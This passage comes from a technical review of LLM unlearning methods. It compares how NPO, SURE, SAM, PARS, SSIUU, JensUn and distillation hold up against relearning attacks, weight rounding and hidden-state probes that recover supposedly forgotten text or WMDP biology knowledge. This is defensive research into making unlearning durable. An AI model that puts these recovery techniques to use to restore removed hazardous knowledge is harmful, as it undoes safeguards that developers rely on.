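| NPO with KLR and SURE | 16.1 | 36.9 | 34.9 |
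| NPO with KLR and simulated rounding | 19.0 | 16.8 | 42.5 |

Both methods stopped most of the recitation from returning, which supports the idea that small weight changes were the main problem in this test. SURE, which was used in the high-rate Books runs described earlier, had less effect on knowledge of the novels' content.

SURE also harms the model's general performance. With GDR, it lowered the retain-set score from 57.0 to 46.1 before rounding, and a fluency score from 570.5 to 505.9. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at 25.2%, but the original model scored only 28.7% and guessing gives 25%, so that test could hardly have shown any damage. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues combined SURE with GA and GDR, the retain-set score rose from 44.2 to 49.3, but the score on a trivia test fell from 6.7 to 0 and a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2. A model can therefore score well on the retain set and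 still be severely damaged elsewhere. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also describe SURE as very sensitive to its settings.

On News, the full version of the simulated-rounding method brought NPO with GDR close to the rounded retrained model on the forget set, with a VerbMem of 21.8 against 18.5 and a KnowMem of 34.3 against 36.0. Its retain-set score was 37.2, compared with 32.0 for SURE and 46.5 for the retrained model. The method also reduced how much text returned under GPTQ and AWQ, so its effect was not limited to one way of rounding. But its main experiments test only quantization, and a model trained with simulated rounding should do well on that test whether or not it still stores the text.

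### Flat and sharp minima

Relearning also changes the weights, so a similar idea might help against it. A minimum of the loss is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, and flat if the loss stays low for some distance around it. If NPO ends in a sharp minimum, a few steps of fine-tuning may be enough to undo the forgetting.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, therefore combined NPO with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an existing technique for finding flat minima. They train the model to keep its forgetting loss low even after the worst small change $\delta$ to its weights:

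$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta),$$

where $\ell_f$ is the NPO loss, $\ell_r$ the retain term and $\rho$ the size of the change. At each step, they move the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the NPO loss fastest, which is roughly the direction that brings the answers back. They compute the gradient there, return to the starting weights and apply that gradient together with the gradient of the retain term. To a first approximation, this adds $\rho\lVert\nabla\ell_f\rVert$ to the loss and so penalizes steep places.

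They tested the method on Zephyr-7B with WMDP's biology questions, and had the model relearn from a few texts in the forget set. The table gives accuracy, so lower is better. The original model's accuracy was about 64% in the experiment by Łucki and colleagues.

| Relearning data | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 texts, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 texts, three passes | 63% | 41% |
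| 60 texts, one pass | 63% | 55% |

SAM slowed the return of the lost accuracy. After three training passes over 20 texts, plain NPO had lost nearly all its effect, while NPO with SAM kept more than half. With 60 texts, though, about three quarters of the lost accuracy came back even with SAM. As in the earlier WMDP tests, so few texts can't have taught the model all these answers, which means much of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. MMLU accuracy was only slightly lower with SAM than with plain NPO, at 42% against 44%, but both are far below the original model's 58%.

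Reisizadeh and colleagues found no such benefit from SAM on MUSE News. After 75 steps of relearning, VerbMem was 41.3 for NPO with SAM and 41.5 for plain NPO. Fan, Jia and colleagues found only modest gains on MUSE. On News, VerbMem rose from zero to 51.5 with SAM and 56.6 without it. On Books, it rose to 58.4 with SAM and 67.5 without it. The two groups therefore disagree on this benchmark only about whether SAM helps a little or not at all. The strong resistance appeared on WMDP, where Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test SAM.

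The results may be weak partly because SAM protects only a very small neighbourhood. Fan, Jia and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.01, which is the total distance moved across about 7 billion weights, or roughly 0.0000001 per weight. Reisizadeh and colleagues relearned at a rate of 0.00002, and with an optimizer such as AdamW, a single step at that rate can move the weights a total distance of about 1.7, well over a hundred times $\rho$. Much of that movement may have no effect on the forgotten text, so the comparison doesn't prove that SAM must fail. But the loss could be flat over a distance of 0.01 and still change steeply further out. Raising $\rho$ to 0.1 reduced the return of the forgotten text on Books somewhat further, to a VerbMem of 53.0, but also lowered the retain-set score from 35.5 to 23.9.

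For NPO specifically, a flat loss also doesn't guarantee that the probability of the answer is stable, because the weight $W$ shrinks during training. But Fan, Jia and colleagues also plotted the ordinary prediction loss, which was smoother around the SAM model than around the plain NPO model.

A third group, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), got a worse result with SAM in *Unlearning That Lasts*. They used 100 questions about little-known historical facts that the model had learned in its original training. They asked each question in many wordings and counted a fact as remembered if any answer was right. NPO with SAM reduced the share of facts remembered to 15%, and relearning raised it to 58%, against 76% for the original model. However, they acknowledge that they couldn't get the method to work on their data. Even before relearning, a judge preferred the model's general answers to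 the original model's only about 10% of the time. They also give no relearning result for plain NPO, so we can't tell whether SAM helped.

### Training against what the model still holds inside

The probes that read forgotten articles out of NPO models' hidden states suggest another change, which is to make such probes fail. Reisizadeh and colleagues do this with PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression). They attach a probe to each of four layers and train it to reproduce the forget-set text. The model then minimizes

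$$\ell_f+\alpha\,\ell_r-\frac{\beta}{4}\sum_{l}\ell_{\text{probe}}^{(l)},$$

where $\ell_f$ is again the NPO loss, $\ell_{\text{probe}}^{(l)}$ is the error of the best probe they can train on layer $l$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the last two terms. The minus sign rewards the model when even the best probes do badly.

They compared PARS with the other changes on MUSE News. The first two columns give scores before and after the 75 steps of relearning, and the third gives the best score among 64 sampled answers.

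| Model | VerbMem | KnowMem | Best of 64 answers | KnowMem on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 | 90.9 | 41.8 |
| SURE | 0.0 → 39.5 | 38.7 → 49.5 | 88.7 | 40.7 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 | 83.3 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 | 80.6 | 41.7 |

Much less recitation returned after PARS, and the retain-set score was the same as for plain NPO. The paper claims that PARS lowered VerbMem after relearning by 61% relative to SAM, and KnowMem by 19%, but the scores in its table give reductions of only 35% and 10%.

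The rise to 26.8 might not be recovered memory, since a retrained model could reach about the same score after the same 75 steps. But even before relearning, PARS had not removed what the model knew about the articles. Its KnowMem was 40.1, compared with 33.1 for MUSE's retrained model.

On TOFU, PARS lowered the entailment score to 13.0, compared with 18.6 for NPO, but both models scored 20.4 after relearning. With 64 samples per question, PARS scored 73.7 and NPO 75.9. Reisizadeh and colleagues also count it as a success that PARS made the forgotten text extremely improbable. On their measure, the original model scored −1.8, NPO −3.6 and PARS −104.6. A lower score isn't necessarily better, because abnormally improbable text poses a privacy risk.

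It is also unclear how much of the information the hidden states have lost. On the question about Elton John's stag party, a probe on layer 28 found the correct year in the NPO model but produced nonsense on the PARS model. Layer 28 was one of the four layers that PARS trained against, so this result mainly shows that the training worked. A harder test would use a different kind of probe on a layer that PARS did not train against. PARS added about two hours to training and needed 15% more memory on News and 50% more on TOFU.

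Yang and colleagues target the neurons that seem to push against an answer without erasing its support. Their method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to an existing unlearning loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}^-}\sum_{(x,y)}\left\lVert A_i^{t-1}-A_i^{t}\right\rVert_2,$$

where $A_i^t$ is a component's influence on the forgotten answer at training step $t$, and $\mathcal{I}^-$ contains the components whose influence is negative. The penalty makes it costly to strengthen the opposition to an answer, so training has to weaken the support instead. It compares each step only with the one before, so slow growth over many steps could still get through.

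SSIUU adds the penalty to GA with GDR, not to NPO. The penalty greatly improved that method on the celebrity questions. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, accuracy on the rest fell from 48.1% without the penalty to 14.8% with it on Llama, and from 27.8% to 4.8% on Qwen. Plain NPO scored 18.3% and 23.3% in the same test. On Llama, the gap between SSIUU and NPO is less than one question, and all four SSIUU and NPO scores are below the 33% expected from guessing afresh. The test therefore can't show that SSIUU removed facts that NPO had left behind.

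The results on TOFU are clearer. Relearning raised ROUGE from 17.8 to 31.8 after SSIUU, and from 19.3 to 45.4 after GA with GDR. The penalty cut the rise by almost half, but without a retrained model to compare against, we can't say how much of the remaining rise was new learning. SSIUU also preserved slightly more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep.

SSIUU also passed a test of the model's internal layers. In the GA model, the right answer could be identified by its unusually low probability in the later layers. After SSIUU, the right answer was more probable than a random wrong one about half the time, as in a model that doesn't know the fact. This is some evidence that SSIUU doesn't hide the answer simply by making it unusually improbable, but a trained probe might still find it.

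### Giving the model another answer

NPO pushes an answer down without specifying a replacement. Singh and colleagues replace the NPO loss altogether with JensUn, which trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea". For each token, JensUn measures the distance between the model's predictions $P$ and a target $Q$ that gives the next token of "No idea" a probability of 1. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

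$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A second term of the same kind keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

This loss can't exceed $\log 2$ per token, and its gradient is small at the start. If the model gives the target token probability $q$, the total size of the gradient with respect to the token scores is $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$, compared with $2(1-q)$ for ordinary training on the same refusal. At $q=0.001$, that is about 0.007 instead of 2. The retain term has no gradient at the start, so ordinary refusal training can damage the model before the retain term begins to correct it, whereas with JensUn the gradients of the two terms grow together.

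On the historical questions, JensUn lowered accuracy from 76% to 0%, and NPO lowered it to 6%. Accuracy on related questions that the models should still answer fell from 60.1% to 56.0% after JensUn and to 44.8% after NPO. After JensUn, about 4% of answers to related questions were refusals or broken text, rising to 9% for questions close to the Cod Wars, one of the forgotten topics.

Singh and colleagues' model also resisted relearning well after 400 steps of unlearning with JensUn. Fine-tuning it on either unrelated facts or the retain set raised accuracy on the forgotten facts from 1% to only 3%. After only 200 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning on the retain set brought accuracy back to 23%. In a stronger test, they retrained the model on the forgotten facts about two of the five topics. After 1,000 steps, it correctly answered 9 of the 60 questions about the other three. Rounding the 400-step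 model's weights to 4 bits recovered none of the forgotten facts.

These results are good, but they all depend on what the model writes. A model that has learned to answer "No idea" consistently would pass the same tests with the facts still in its weights. Łucki and colleagues found that ten examples could undo ordinary refusal training, so if JensUn also teaches refusal, that refusal is much more durable. Probing the model's hidden states, or giving it multiple-choice questions without the option to refuse, would help settle whether the facts are still there.

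### Moving the behaviour into a fresh model

All these methods start from weights that contain the facts. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a way to replace those weights. A developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method to a model, the teacher, then trains a second model, the student, to copy the teacher's predictions, which is called distillation. The student starts from random weights or, in a variant, from a partly reset copy of the teacher.

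In the experiments with random starting weights, some models had learned English and Korean, and others English and arithmetic. The teachers had gone through GA with a retain term, RMU or a method called MaxEnt, but not NPO. Each student trained on the same texts as the original model, for the same number of steps, but learned to match the teacher's predictions. The researchers then put three models through relearning: the teacher, the student and a model trained on filtered data, which is a control that most studies of NPO lack.

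The main finding is that distillation makes forgetting more robust to relearning. The student learns to behave like the unlearned teacher but doesn't inherit its weights. If the student behaves like the teacher and yet relearns more slowly, the teacher's weights must have held something useful for relearning that its predictions did not pass on. This suggests that the original unlearning had suppressed at least part of the knowledge rather than removed it.

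This gives a better reason to expect removal than a failed attack does, but distillation can make forgetting more durable only for facts that the teacher's outputs no longer reveal. If an NPO model still gives an answer in other words, or answers questions about articles it no longer recites, its student would probably learn to do the same.

The other obstacle is that training a student from random weights requires the compute that unlearning was meant to save. Starting from a partly reset copy of the teacher could require less, but the student may also keep more of the knowledge that was suppressed in the teacher.

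### Does passing one test predict passing another?

Passing the rounding test predicts little about whether a model will resist relearning. After rounding, the model unlearned with SURE kept its recitation on News near the retrained model's level, but after 75 steps of relearning it had regained almost as much as the plain NPO model. This makes sense because rounding changes the weights without using any information about the forgotten text, whereas relearning trains the model on related text. The collapsed GA model in the experiment by Xu, Yue and colleagues showed the same pattern.

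The reverse prediction is more plausible, because if training on related text can't bring a fact back, an undirected change such as rounding the weights probably won't either. JensUn fits this pattern, but it is only one method, and the published results for PARS, SSIUU and NPO with SAM don't include a rounding test.

Relearning and repeated questions rank the methods differently. In the News results, SAM did no better than plain NPO after relearning but leaked noticeably less over 64 samples. SURE regained slightly less than SAM after relearning but leaked more. Even the same kind of test can give different results on different benchmarks, as it did for SAM on WMDP and MUSE, and for PARS on MUSE and TOFU.

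PARS is the best sign that one change to NPO can help on several tests. Its training used only probes, yet on News it beat the other NPO variants in both the relearning and repeated-question tests. On TOFU it only tied with NPO, so its advantage doesn't extend to every dataset. To find out whether a modified NPO has removed a fact, a developer therefore needs to include a test that wasn't used to design or tune the method, and to run the same test on a retrained model.
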